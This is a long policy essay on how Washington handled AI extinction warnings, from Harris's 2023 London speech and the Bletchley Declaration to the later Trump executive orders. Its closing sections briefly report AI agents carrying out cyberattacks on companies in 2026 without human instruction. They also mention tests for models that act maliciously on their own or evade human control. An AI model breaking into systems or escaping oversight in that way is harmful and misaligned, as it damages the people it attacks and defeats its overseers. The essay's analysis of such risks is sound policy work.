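When Sunak welcomed Harris to Downing Street on the evening of her speech, he called her a leader on the topic and told her, "Your speech today was incredibly significant", according to The American Presidency Project's *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting* (2023). He did not say which part he meant. Hosts are expected to compliment their guests in front of reporters, so the remark is little evidence of whether he accepted her definition of safety. The official account of their meeting, The American Presidency Project's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, records a shared commitment to rules that reflect democratic values and to technology that "equitably improves people's lives", which either of them could have endorsed before the speech.

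On a Politico podcast, Sunak rejected the idea that Washington had upstaged him, saying "I think actually the opposite". He said he was pleased that the United States had timed both the speech and the executive order to coincide with his summit. At his closing press conference he called the American institute "a very welcome development", Bloomberg reported. The Jersey Evening Post's *Vice president Harris sets out measures* noted that Downing Street had dismissed suggestions that Harris might overshadow the summit.

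Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official for the summit, told reporters at Bletchley Park that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown". He said companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful than current ones, and added, "These are near term risks." Politico's article of 1 November, which the Tech Oversight Project later reprinted, presented his remarks as rebutting the charge that the summit had ignored near-term risks.

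Clifford had a point that a model that could help someone make a pathogen should not be treated as a distant risk if it is months away. But his answer dealt only with how soon frontier models might become dangerous, and Harris's complaint was also about who gets hurt and by what. A faulty benefits algorithm need not be a frontier model, and it would have stayed off the main agenda however quickly frontier models advanced. An American official replied along these lines to Politico, saying that the two countries agreed on a lot but that Harris had been "very clear" about issues the whole world should work on together.

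Sunak at first kept to the extinction warning despite this pressure. Arriving at the summit on 2 November, he said there was a case for believing that AI might pose risks on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. But by the closing press conference he had stopped naming existential risk, and Mowshowitz supposed that he was trying to preserve the consensus. Keeping 28 countries in agreement would be enough to explain the change, and nothing ties it to Harris in particular.

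### Was Washington competing for leadership?

Much of the press treated the episode as a contest between governments. Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt opened their Politico article with "Kamala just showed Rishi who's boss" and called the day "a raw show of U.S. power". They described Harris's emphasis on present harms as a "gentle rebuke" to the summit. Bloomberg concluded that the United States was reluctant to cede much leadership on AI to its British ally. MacAskill and Coulter (2023) reported for Reuters, in *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum'*, that some British executives and lawmakers suspected Washington of trying to overshadow Sunak.

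If they were right, the argument about the meaning of safety was partly a means to another end, and it is weaker evidence of how seriously Washington took the risk of extinction. A good deal of evidence supports them. The briefing from Harris's office, as Bilbassy-Charters relayed it, included the aim to "re-assert US global leadership on AI". Stickings had quoted the same aim on 31 October in *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks*, so the wording was not a mistake made on the day. Aides told Politico that Harris wanted every country, including Britain, to use the American approach as its blueprint. They also recalled that in June she had pressed colleagues for a timeline for finishing the executive order as fast as possible. Officials said she wanted announcements to make and a finished order to tout.

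According to Bloomberg, Harris spoke away from the conference to get more press attention. Her office had helped get civil society into the summit, but two sources told MacAskill and Coulter that she had invited research groups to a closed event at the embassy that Wednesday, which might make some of them leave Bletchley Park early. Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder of the London firm Builder.ai, said this undermined the summit's "core focus". A source in Britain's technology department did not mind the American "policy blitz" but would "obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early".

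On 26 October, Sunak announced a British AI safety institute, which he called the world's first. Raimondo announced an American one six days later. Anand Menon, director of the research organization UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit" and that the timing was "insensitive".

The evidence for rivalry over the American institute is weaker than it looks. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had informed Britain of the institute months earlier, and that the two governments had planned for the announcement to coincide with the summit. An American official also described close cooperation. Both officials had reason to play down a quarrel. But the British official passed up a complaint that would have won London some sympathy, and the claim of advance notice was specific enough to be risky if false. Sunak could also count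 a partner institute in the United States as a success for his summit, since most of the companies whose models he wanted to test were there.

Rivalry explains the timing, the choice of the embassy and the brass band that Politico reported there well, but it explains what Harris said less well. She had combined security with civil rights in May, before Britain had announced any summit, and had devoted her July meeting to present harms, when there was no foreign leader to compete with. If Washington had wanted only prestige, it could have claimed the lead on Britain's own subject without contesting the definition of safety. Its new reporting rules for the largest models were to be mandatory, while Britain's taskforce depended on voluntary access.

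Shifting the discussion to discrimination and consumer protection put Britain at a disadvantage, because Sunak had decided against new laws and planned no AI bill for the coming session of Parliament. The administration thought a broad agenda was good policy, and it also made Britain look timid. The policy and competitive motives therefore supported each other, and nobody outside the White House can say how much each mattered. At most, the evidence suggests that competition explains when and where Harris spoke better than it explains her argument.

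Researchers and civil society leaders told the Washington Post that Sunak was stressing distant dangers to court technology companies without having to regulate them. Reggie Babin, a lawyer and former Senate aide, thought Britain was reluctant to limit an industry it was still trying to grow. That industry had attracted $4.4 billion of investment the previous year, less than a tenth of the American figure, according to Stanford data cited by Bloomberg. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind argued for the British agenda, saying that containing the longer-term risk was just as important as reducing bias and disinformation, and that discussion of that risk should not wait until the eve of human-level AI.

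Later assessments were more favourable to both governments. Nover, in *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, thought Biden's order had taken some attention from Sunak, but quoted Dev Saxena of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who credited Downing Street with "a great event" and the White House with the more detailed policy. Gill judged that Sunak's gamble had paid off, but acknowledged the debate over whether the Americans had upstaged him. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) attributed the "upstaged" coverage to general pessimism about Britain.

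The White House promoted different coverage. On the afternoon of the speech, Harris's staff issued a release, The American Presidency Project's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, that recommended four press reports. None of their headlines was about Harris upstaging Sunak. The New York Times headline was "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris".

### Campaigners and critics

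The warmest response came from American advocacy groups. On 10 November the Tech Oversight Project (2023) published a letter to Harris, co-signed by 18 other organizations, including Public Citizen, Access Now, Encode Justice and the country's two largest teachers' unions. The groups commended her for "shifting public attention" to discriminatory algorithms, deepfakes, facial recognition and disinformation, and repeated three of her four examples almost word for word. They added a British example, a fake recording of the opposition leader Keir Starmer that had circulated online, and asked Congress to act with the same urgency.

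The letter does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or the survival of humanity, although Harris had begun her speech with them. In the accompanying release, the Tech Oversight Project praised her for choosing today's harms "over industry-led talking points". Harris had not quite expressed that preference, since she had said that governments must manage both kinds of danger. The praise is useful evidence of how the speech sounded to people who already agreed with the part about current harms.

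The letter is a limited measure of civil rights and labor opinion. Of the ten groups at Harris's July meeting, only Encode Justice signed. The two teachers' unions were the only unions on the list, and there is little other record of organized labor's response to the speech. Mowshowitz mentions a separate letter from British trade unions and others, which the AI researcher Gary Marcus also signed. It called the summit a lost opportunity and said big technology companies had dominated it. That letter criticized Sunak's event and did not address Harris's definition.

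People worried about extinction also left little on record about the speech. Mowshowitz is one of the most prolific writers in that camp, but his long review of the summit, *On the UK Summit*, does not discuss the speech. He regretted that Biden's order had somewhat overshadowed the summit, but he was mainly disappointed by the Declaration, which he thought neglected existential risk, and by Sunak's closing remarks. "Catastrophic is not as good as existential or extinction but will have to do," he wrote. The campaign group Control AI objected to the same omissions. PauseAI, another campaign group, welcomed testing before release but wanted rules that apply before training begins.

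They may have said nothing about Harris because they cared more about texts that governments had signed than about a speech, or because they thought the reporting rules in the executive order mattered more than her choice of emphasis. Mowshowitz rejected the idea that the two kinds of risk compete. When Kanjun Qiu, a participant, reported that an early speaker at the summit had dismissed the "false debate" between them, Mowshowitz agreed emphatically and called the supposed trade-off "itself a distraction". He could therefore have welcomed Harris's conclusion, but he was not an admirer of hers. A section of his newsletter that December, *AI #41*, is headed "Somehow This Is The Actual Vice President".

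The complaint one might have expected from that camp appeared in The Spectator, a British conservative magazine. In *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI*, Colwell called the speech "impressively rubbish". He thought Harris had retreated into the civil rights language she knew best, when sometimes the issue was that the technology "might kill all of us". He unfairly said that she had acknowledged this danger only indirectly, since she had said that AI threats could endanger humanity's existence. But he was right that she had passed over it quickly, and her omission of loss of control strengthens his case.

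His other argument was that people already do everything in her four examples without AI. Insurers drop older customers by mistake, courts imprison innocent people, and disinformation is as old as politics. Colwell thought AI was meant to correct such errors, and Harris had given no sign that it might. But Harris did not claim that AI invented these harms, and what matters is whether it makes them more or less common. That varies from case to case: a well-tested system might wrongly reject fewer people than tired clerks do, while a bad one can repeat the same mistake across thousands of files before anyone notices. Colwell's argument would also apply to biological weapons, which people made long before AI, yet he still worried about them.

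He ended by sorting everyone into two camps. He put Elon Musk and Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to Boris Johnson, among those who thought AI might kill everyone, and Harris and Nick Clegg of Meta among those who thought such talk concealed the real problem of bias. Harris had never said that it concealed anything, and Lieu, who had signed both the extinction statement and the letter asking for an inclusive definition, would fit in neither camp.

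## Whether Washington accepted, diluted or contested the extinction warning

Accepting the extinction warning would have meant calling the danger real, signing texts that named it, and backing those texts with rules, money or institutions on a similar scale. The Biden administration did some of this in 2023, though how much depends on what one thinks the warning demanded.

### Acceptance and the campaigners' own test

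The best evidence that Washington accepted the warning is that Vice President Harris said AI could endanger humanity's existence. In the official transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she called the threats profound "without question". Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, written in July 2024 when she was about to become the Democratic nominee, concluded that she "takes those risks seriously" and treated her interest in present harms as an addition to that concern. The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government and signed by the United States, went further than Harris in one respect by including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which she left out.

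Harris came close to the extinction statement's phrase "risk of extinction from AI" but did not use it. Other leaders had been more explicit. Sunak quoted the statement in full, and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, echoed the phrase in the European Parliament that September.

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, looked for official and expert statements that acknowledged extreme risks. The five American statements on safety that they quote come from two witnesses at Senate hearings and from members of Congress, and none comes from the White House. Representative Don Beyer, for example, thought that lawmakers had to consider serious researchers' warnings of human extinction even if the odds were one in a thousand. Wasil and Durgin did not try to be comprehensive,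 so this only weakly suggests that explicit acceptance was more common in Congress than in the administration.

Miotti and Wasil (2023), who wanted governments to recognize the extinction risk, set a stricter test. In *Taking control*, a paper from the campaign group Control AI, they graded the summit's possible outcomes before it took place. An insufficient outcome would rely on voluntary measures and let companies govern themselves and keep building ever larger models. An adequate one would acknowledge the extinction risk and agree in principle on three responses: limits on further growth, proof of safety before anyone develops or deploys very advanced systems, and work towards an international regime. An excellent one would add concrete limits on model size and a commitment to end the race towards artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people across most tasks.

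The American position compares with the conditions for "adequate" as follows.

| Condition | Harris's speech | Bletchley Declaration | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge that frontier development poses an extinction risk | Danger to humanity's existence, from misuse | "Catastrophic" harm | National security risks |
| Agree to limit the growth of models | No | No | No, only reporting above a threshold |
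| Make developers prove safety first | No, only submit test results | No, though it gives them a strong responsibility for safety | No, only report test results |
| Make an international regime a priority | Common rules and norms for AI in general | More summits and a research network | International cooperation in general |

On this scale the American position was insufficient, although its mandatory reporting rules were better than the voluntary measures that Miotti and Wasil had feared. They wanted to forbid anyone outside a single international institution from training a model with more than 10^24 operations, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. Biden's order required companies to report general models above 10^26 operations, a hundred times as many. A company could therefore have trained a model with 50 times the computation that Miotti and Wasil would have allowed without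 having to report it under the general threshold.

They had suggested that an American president might begin by issuing an order that capped computing power. Under their proposal, a government would then register large training runs in a database, open a direct line to the developers, and rehearse shutting a system down. Biden's order provided something like the register, but not the cap or a means of shutting systems down.

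This scale arguably measures support for a particular programme more than belief in the danger. Dario Amodei had signed the extinction statement, yet Miotti and Wasil spent several pages attacking the kind of voluntary safety policy that his company, Anthropic, had just adopted. The statement said only that reducing the risk should be a global priority, so someone could fully agree with it and still think a cap at 10^24 operations was a mistake.

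The demand for proof of safety came from scientists as well as a campaign group. On 31 October 2023, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, called for developers of the most advanced models to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross agreed red lines. Wasil and Durgin also quote the scientists' request that developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Washington did not require developers to do either.

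Some commentators were more favourable. A forum post, *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, noted that the text stopped short of mentioning AI takeover or everyone dying, but still graded the wording "maybe B+". In *On the UK Summit*, Mowshowitz was pleased that governments had got as far as acknowledging catastrophic risks, but worried that national security officials were "not bought in to anything but threats of misuse by foreign adversaries". That description fits the speech well but is too sweeping for the order, under which companies were asked about self-replicating models. The administration accepted that AI could cause catastrophes and began to collect information about them, but it signed no document in 2023 accepting that preventing extinction should be a priority in its own right.

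### Dilution and the competition for attention

Dilution would mean that officials kept mentioning threats to humanity, but more briefly each time, while spending their time and money elsewhere. There are signs of this in the two days Harris spent on the subject in Britain. Her definition on 1 November put threats to humanity first, but her staff's summary of it on 2 November left them out. The foundations that pledged $200 million did not list biological weapons or loss of control among their subjects.

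But Washington had no earlier extinction policy to dilute. Before Biden's executive order, its firmest commitments on large-scale dangers were voluntary promises from AI companies. Section 4.2 of the order, issued two days before Harris's speech, made reporting on such dangers a legal duty, and most of the order's demands on private companies concerned them. If the administration was diluting the warning, it was doing so in speeches while strengthening the rules. Harris might still have led other governments to pay less attention to extinction, which would matter because a vice president's speech reaches people who will never read the order.

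Whether a longer list of harms has this effect is a factual question, and it can be broken up in the same way as the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis of that complaint, examines whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes attention away from present harms. Warnings about extinction may have coincided with a surge of investment in AI, for instance, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge.

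There is little evidence that Harris diluted the warning. Sunak did not mention existential risk at the end of the summit, but nothing links his silence to her speech. The Declaration omits extinction, but it came too early for her speech to have shaped it.

#### What the survey experiments tested

The best experiments on competing stories about AI are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through the panel Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice.

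One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as an existential danger. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the groups' reactions. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

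The headlines about existential danger raised how capable people thought AI was of causing such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, the same headlines also raised how capable people thought AI was of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points, though the third gave only weak support for this.

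One exception came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential danger rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted p-value of 0.051, against 0.05). The larger third experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi's title is therefore a little stronger than their findings, which they describe more carefully as no consistent evidence of distraction.

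Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of both about equally. Miotti and Wasil cite polls in which Americans ranked preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" as the most important goal of AI policy. These results can both be true, because people may want to prevent a catastrophe even if they don't expect it to happen.

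#### The opposite effect

These experiments answer the complaint that the extinction warning draws attention away from biased software and deepfakes. Testing whether Harris diluted the warning means asking the reverse question, whether people who hear about biased software and deepfakes worry less about extinction. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about immediate harms and could have helped to answer this, but the regression results in their article concern the effects of the existential headlines. The two effects need not be symmetrical. Hearing about immediate harms might make extinction seem remote even if hearing about extinction doesn't reduce worry about immediate harms.

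The closest evidence comes from Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages about AI on the public. They argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They found that concern about AI rises when the message is about harms closer to people's daily lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. This suggests that Harris's approach could have increased public support for governing AI.

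The study does not show what would happen to concern about extinction in particular. A voter who becomes worried about AI and jobs may want retraining schemes and have no opinion on whether models can copy themselves. Its harms also differ from Harris's four examples.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues, more optimistically, that people concerned about one danger from AI are generally concerned about others too. It cites Hoes and Gilardi's results, and treats them as more credible because Hoes, who called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom", did not seem sympathetic to that worry. Ted Lieu, who signed both the extinction statement and the congressional letter to Harris, held both concerns, whereas the Tech Oversight Project's letter to her mentioned only present harms.

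*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against a simple theory that individuals are distracted, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can worry about two things at once, but an agency that hires five people to examine hiring software has five fewer salaries for testing models. Dilution therefore remains possible, but the 2023 evidence for it consists mainly of emphasis and omissions, and the order is evidence against it.

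### Contesting the threat, its priority or its name

A government could contest the warning by denying that the threat exists, denying that it should come first, or challenging the right of those who issued the warning to define "AI safety". Harris's critics and admirers have often failed to distinguish between these positions.

#### Whether the threat exists

People who rejected the threat itself said so plainly. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and contrasted them with "actual risks". A week later, the *Washington Post* described the danger as "a purely hypothetical risk".

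Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support, definitions of AI that relied on consciousness or sentience, and little discussion of who owns the infrastructure. They want regulators to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how companies and governments use AI. Their criticism of those papers may be right, but it does not settle whether the danger is real. They included only papers indexed in two academic databases, while acknowledging that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so the best arguments may lie outside their sample. Arguments that humans could lose control of AI also do not depend on machine consciousness, since a system could pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything.

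Harris took none of these positions. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called her speech "arguably" a more diplomatic version of the sceptics' criticism of the summit. Like the sceptics, she asked for attention to discrimination and disinformation. But many of them wanted that attention because they thought extinction was a fantasy, whereas Harris wanted it in addition to action on threats to humanity.

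#### Whether it should come first

Harris did disagree with someone about which risks should come first, though it is harder to say with whom. Her staff presented the speech as a reply to people who wanted an "overriding focus" on catastrophe. Fortune (2024) wrote that she "made waves by pivoting to present-day concerns" at an event devoted to potential catastrophes.

Britain had not asked for an overriding focus, but the summit's agenda implied a priority by devoting two days of ministers' time mainly to frontier models. Frank reported that many civil rights and labor advocates feared policymakers were abandoning their causes, and that most of the civil society groups in town for the summit met at the British Library because they were not on the guest list. Harris contested the priority given to frontier models, but she never suggested that wrongful arrests should come before biological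 weapons.

#### Who may define "AI safety"

The most open dispute was over how to define an existential threat. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle* (2023), the White House transcript of her exchange with reporters on 2 November, Harris said existential threats should be defined "not only by what they may be but who they may harm". She added that civil society had an important voice in "defining safety, defining risk, and defining who is vulnerable". Harris was claiming for people who understood the technology's victims a share of the authority that the laboratories and researchers behind the May statement had claimed for their technical knowledge.

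Brian Chen, policy director of the research organization Data & Society, shared Harris's concern for those victims but criticized this move most sharply. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), he wrote that politicians like Harris were joining two camps under one phrase, and that the phrase belonged to the extinction camp. He called this smart politics, but thought that once advocates accepted "safety" as the goal, they would get audits, standards and reporting requirements and lose the chance to challenge mass data collection or the declining power of workers.

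Chen's precedent was the Truman administration's "right to safety and security". According to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, whose book he cites, Truman's officials used that phrase to protect Black Americans from mob violence. By defining the problem as lawless violence, they helped to legitimize lawful violence. Reform came to mean better police procedure, and the police and prisons grew.

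Chen's prediction fits the order quite well, since most of what the order offered workers and tenants was guidance and reports. The analogy is weaker as an explanation, because Biden could not have banned workplace surveillance by executive order whatever he called the problem, and anti-discrimination law still applied to companies that used the word "safety". Avoiding the word would also have had a drawback, since the new institute and the summits would have kept using it. Chen thought Harris had made civil rights a branch of safety, while Colwell, the Spectator's critic, thought she had turned a threat to everyone into a civil rights issue.

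The record supports two of the three kinds of contestation, a dispute over priority and a stronger one over the definition, but contains no dispute over whether the danger exists.

### Threat and risk in the language of the order

Securitization theory can show both how Washington spoke about AI and what it thought should be done. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press, and identified two ways of turning AI into a security issue.

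In threat-based securitization, a speaker identifies a direct danger to something's survival, often from a named adversary, and uses it to justify exceptional measures such as secrecy or action outside the normal rules. An official might warn, for example, that China will use AI to defeat the United States unless Washington acts at once. In risk-based securitization, the speaker describes conditions that might lead to harm and calls for precautions, such as monitoring and safety margins. An official might call for developers to test their models in case something goes wrong. In ordinary politics, people treat an issue as one good to trade off against others.

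Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compared Executive Order 14110 with a report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" and "adversary", and counted how often they used each one. "Risk" made up 42.24 per cent of all codings in the order. "Regulation" made up 20.32 per cent in the order but only 3.34 per cent in the commission's report, while "militarization" made up 1.60 per cent in the order and 10.67 per cent in the report. The report referred to China 696 times.

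The order therefore differs in kind from the May statement, which the same study classes as threat-based. Washington recast a warning about human extinction as a set of risks for agencies to manage. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see this as typical of administrative bodies, which tend to turn extraordinary concerns into routine work.

The percentages are shares of the codes in a document, not of its words, and they depend on how the researchers chose and applied the codes. The article reports no test of whether a second coder would get the same figures. The comparison is also between a 2023 presidential order and a text that the references identify as the commission's 2019 interim report, which came three years before ChatGPT. A commission on national security will write about military matters under any president. A Congressional Research Service report in the sample, titled *Artificial Intelligence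 and National Security*, scored 43.7 per cent for "militarization". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that the difference between the Trump and Biden administrations may also have played a part, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

More basically, the code "risk" covers both a biased tenant-screening program and an engineered virus, so a high score cannot show which of them worried the drafters. A government could have produced the 42 per cent score whether it accepted the extinction warning or diluted it.

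The figures do not describe Harris either. The article does not discuss or cite the London speech, and it does not list all 25 texts. Its search for government material focused on the websites of executive departments, where a vice president's speech would be easy to miss. Anyone who applies the distinction to her speech cannot cite the study as having done so.

### From humanity to individuals and democracy

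By that distinction, Harris's speech combined both approaches. She used the language of threat, with "existential" in each of her four questions, but asked for ordinary political remedies. She said that in "a constitutional government like the United States" the executive and the legislature should work together to pass laws, which suggests that she was not seeking exceptional powers.

The mixture follows from what she was trying to protect. The argument for exceptional measures to protect humanity is that nobody would survive to correct a mistake. But if a man has lost his health cover, a court or an appeals office can correct the mistake, and he needs it to work quickly and fairly. Suspending normal rules would probably hurt him, because they protect him. Widening the list of things under threat therefore weakens the case for emergency action, even if every item on it is serious.

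The type of threat also affects who needs to cooperate. A threat to humanity requires agreement among the great powers, and China has as much reason to fear it as the United States. A national government, a state or even a city can handle a threat to one person. A threat to democracy falls between these and involves an adversary. Harris gave Russian interference as an example, and Frank noted recent indications that China's government was using generative AI for disinformation aimed at the United States. It is much harder to enlist China in defending American democracy against Chinese interference than in preventing extinction.

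Buzan and Waever argued that groups the size of a state or civilization make more durable referent objects than humanity does. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest this is because such groups have a clearer outsider to define themselves against. On that view, Harris's appeal to democracy was likely to persuade Americans for longer than the appeal to humanity, but it was a poorer basis for an agreement with Beijing.

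Washington took no exceptional measures in 2023, such as stopping a training run, capping computing power or requiring a licence to build a large model. The reporting duty came closest, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells place it within normal politics because regulators of medicines and aircraft routinely make similar demands. They think a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every powerful model would probably need securitization first.

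*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, helps explain the result. It argues that stories of existential risk can put AI on the security agenda everywhere, but each government then acts through its own institutions and habits. Washington could act through a standards agency, a defense statute and many departments used to writing guidance.

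The warning may have had a practical effect even without emergency measures. A state can reduce a danger to everyone while acting only in its own interest. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recall that the United States ended its biological weapons programme to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and that this made the whole world safer. The order's rules on synthetic DNA could work in the same way, since a pathogen that nobody builds in the United States cannot spread from there to other countries. Loss of control over AI is harder for one country to address alone, because rules that bind American laboratories do not protect against a system built elsewhere.

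## What became of the two halves of the American position

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's AI policy, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to the presidency. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders together. The reasons given in Federal Register's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions, Executive Order 14148* (2025) are that diversity policies had corrupted American institutions, open borders had endangered the public, and "climate extremism" had done economic damage. Trump made no argument that day about either kind of AI risk.

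Both halves of Harris's position thus lost their main legal support at once, but the government kept working on parts of both catastrophic risk and present harm. Officials continued to test whether advanced models could help with hacking and weapons, though companies took part voluntarily. Rules on the government's own use of AI survived in a shorter form, and Congress made abusive deepfakes, one of Harris's four examples, a federal crime. The Trump administration opposed work on discrimination and misinformation. Loss of control, which Harris had not mentioned in London, had the weakest place in American policy until AI systems began breaking into companies in 2026.

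### What the revocation undid

Revoking an order cancels the president's instructions, but a memorandum or agreement that an agency has made usually stays in place until somebody withdraws it. Most of the fixed deadlines in Biden's order fell within a year, so by January 2025 agencies had finished much of the work. Trump therefore needed a second order. In Executive Order 14179 of 23 January, which the Federal Register (2025) published a week later, he told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

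The only fault in AI systems that the order mentions is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It says American dominance would promote national security, but does not mention what a dangerous model might do. Trump also gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

Biden had used the national emergency over cyberattacks as the basis for his plan to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for this in January 2024 but had not completed it. Because that part of the order relied on the emergency, Trump reported the order's revocation to Congress under the emergency laws, in a letter of 17 March published in The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

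### From compulsory reports to voluntary access

The requirement that companies report their largest models had been the strongest evidence that Washington took catastrophic risk seriously, and it was among the first measures to be dropped. The Commerce Department began with a survey in early 2024. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter, with the threshold for models kept at 10^26 operations. The bureau had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order that had called for it.

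Republicans had never accepted the Defense Production Act as the legal basis for the reporting duty. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-led the House's work on AI with Ted Lieu, hoped in March 2025 that Trump's action plan would keep the "common sense" parts of Biden's order, according to Tech Brew's *Policymakers weigh in on the future of US AI regulation* (2025). But he criticized the order's use of the act.

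Trump issued no comparable order for more than 16 months. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a different arrangement with developers.

| | Biden's order of 2023 | Trump's order of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How a model qualifies | Computing power used in training, as an interim test | Hacking ability, on a classified benchmark |
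| Who sets the line | Commerce Department | Director of the National Security Agency |
| What developers provide | Plans, security measures and red-team results | Access to the model itself, for up to 30 days |
| When they provide it | While developing the model | Before giving the model to other trusted partners |
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary |

The newer arrangement could give officials more information in one respect, because an official with access to a model can look for problems that its developer missed. Under the interim rules of 2023, a company that had run no tests had no results to send. Good tests of what a model can do are also a better guide to danger than the amount of computation that went into it. But a developer who expects unwelcome results can decline to take part. Trump specified that the order does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval, and the law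 firm Pillsbury notes that officials reportedly edited the text in response to industry concerns.

The order also covers a narrower range of risks. Its benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify. The order does not address systems that evade human control, which Biden's definition had covered. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. This is a sensible response to criminals, but it is much harder to apply when AI agents break in without human instruction.

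The law firm McDermott treated the June order as a change of direction in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order did depart from the policy of 2025, but national security had also been the basis of Biden's reporting rules. The two presidents differed most over whether the government could make reporting mandatory.

Events soon tested the voluntary approach. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, ABC News, 2026). The White House finished its framework for testing models' hacking ability in August, weeks after rogue agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). Trump had ordered the framework in June with a 60-day deadline, so the attacks did not prompt it, but they made it look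 more necessary.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September. There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a published test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. There is a weaker case for keeping the public from knowing what the companies had agreed to do. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for strengthening the June order and objected to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs based on faith in institutions rather than verifiable evidence.

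### The AI Safety Institute under three names

Harris had announced an institute whose remit included guidance on discrimination and privacy as well as tests for dangerous capabilities. Within a year, while Biden was still president, its best-known work had a narrower focus. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart then tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, but not harms such as biased hiring decisions or false medical denials.

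Biden confirmed that emphasis in a national security memorandum on 24 October 2024. He made the institute the government's main contact with companies for voluntary safety tests and gave it 180 days to test at least two frontier models. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with offensive hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. By including the last two, Biden put a version of the loss-of-control problem on the institute's agenda more clearly than Harris had in London.

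The same package also addressed present harms. A framework accompanying the memorandum prohibited national security agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons, or to disadvantage individuals unlawfully because of their race or sex. Biden had promised the memorandum in Executive Order 14110, so it fell within the review that Trump ordered in Executive Order 14179, although that order does not mention it by name.

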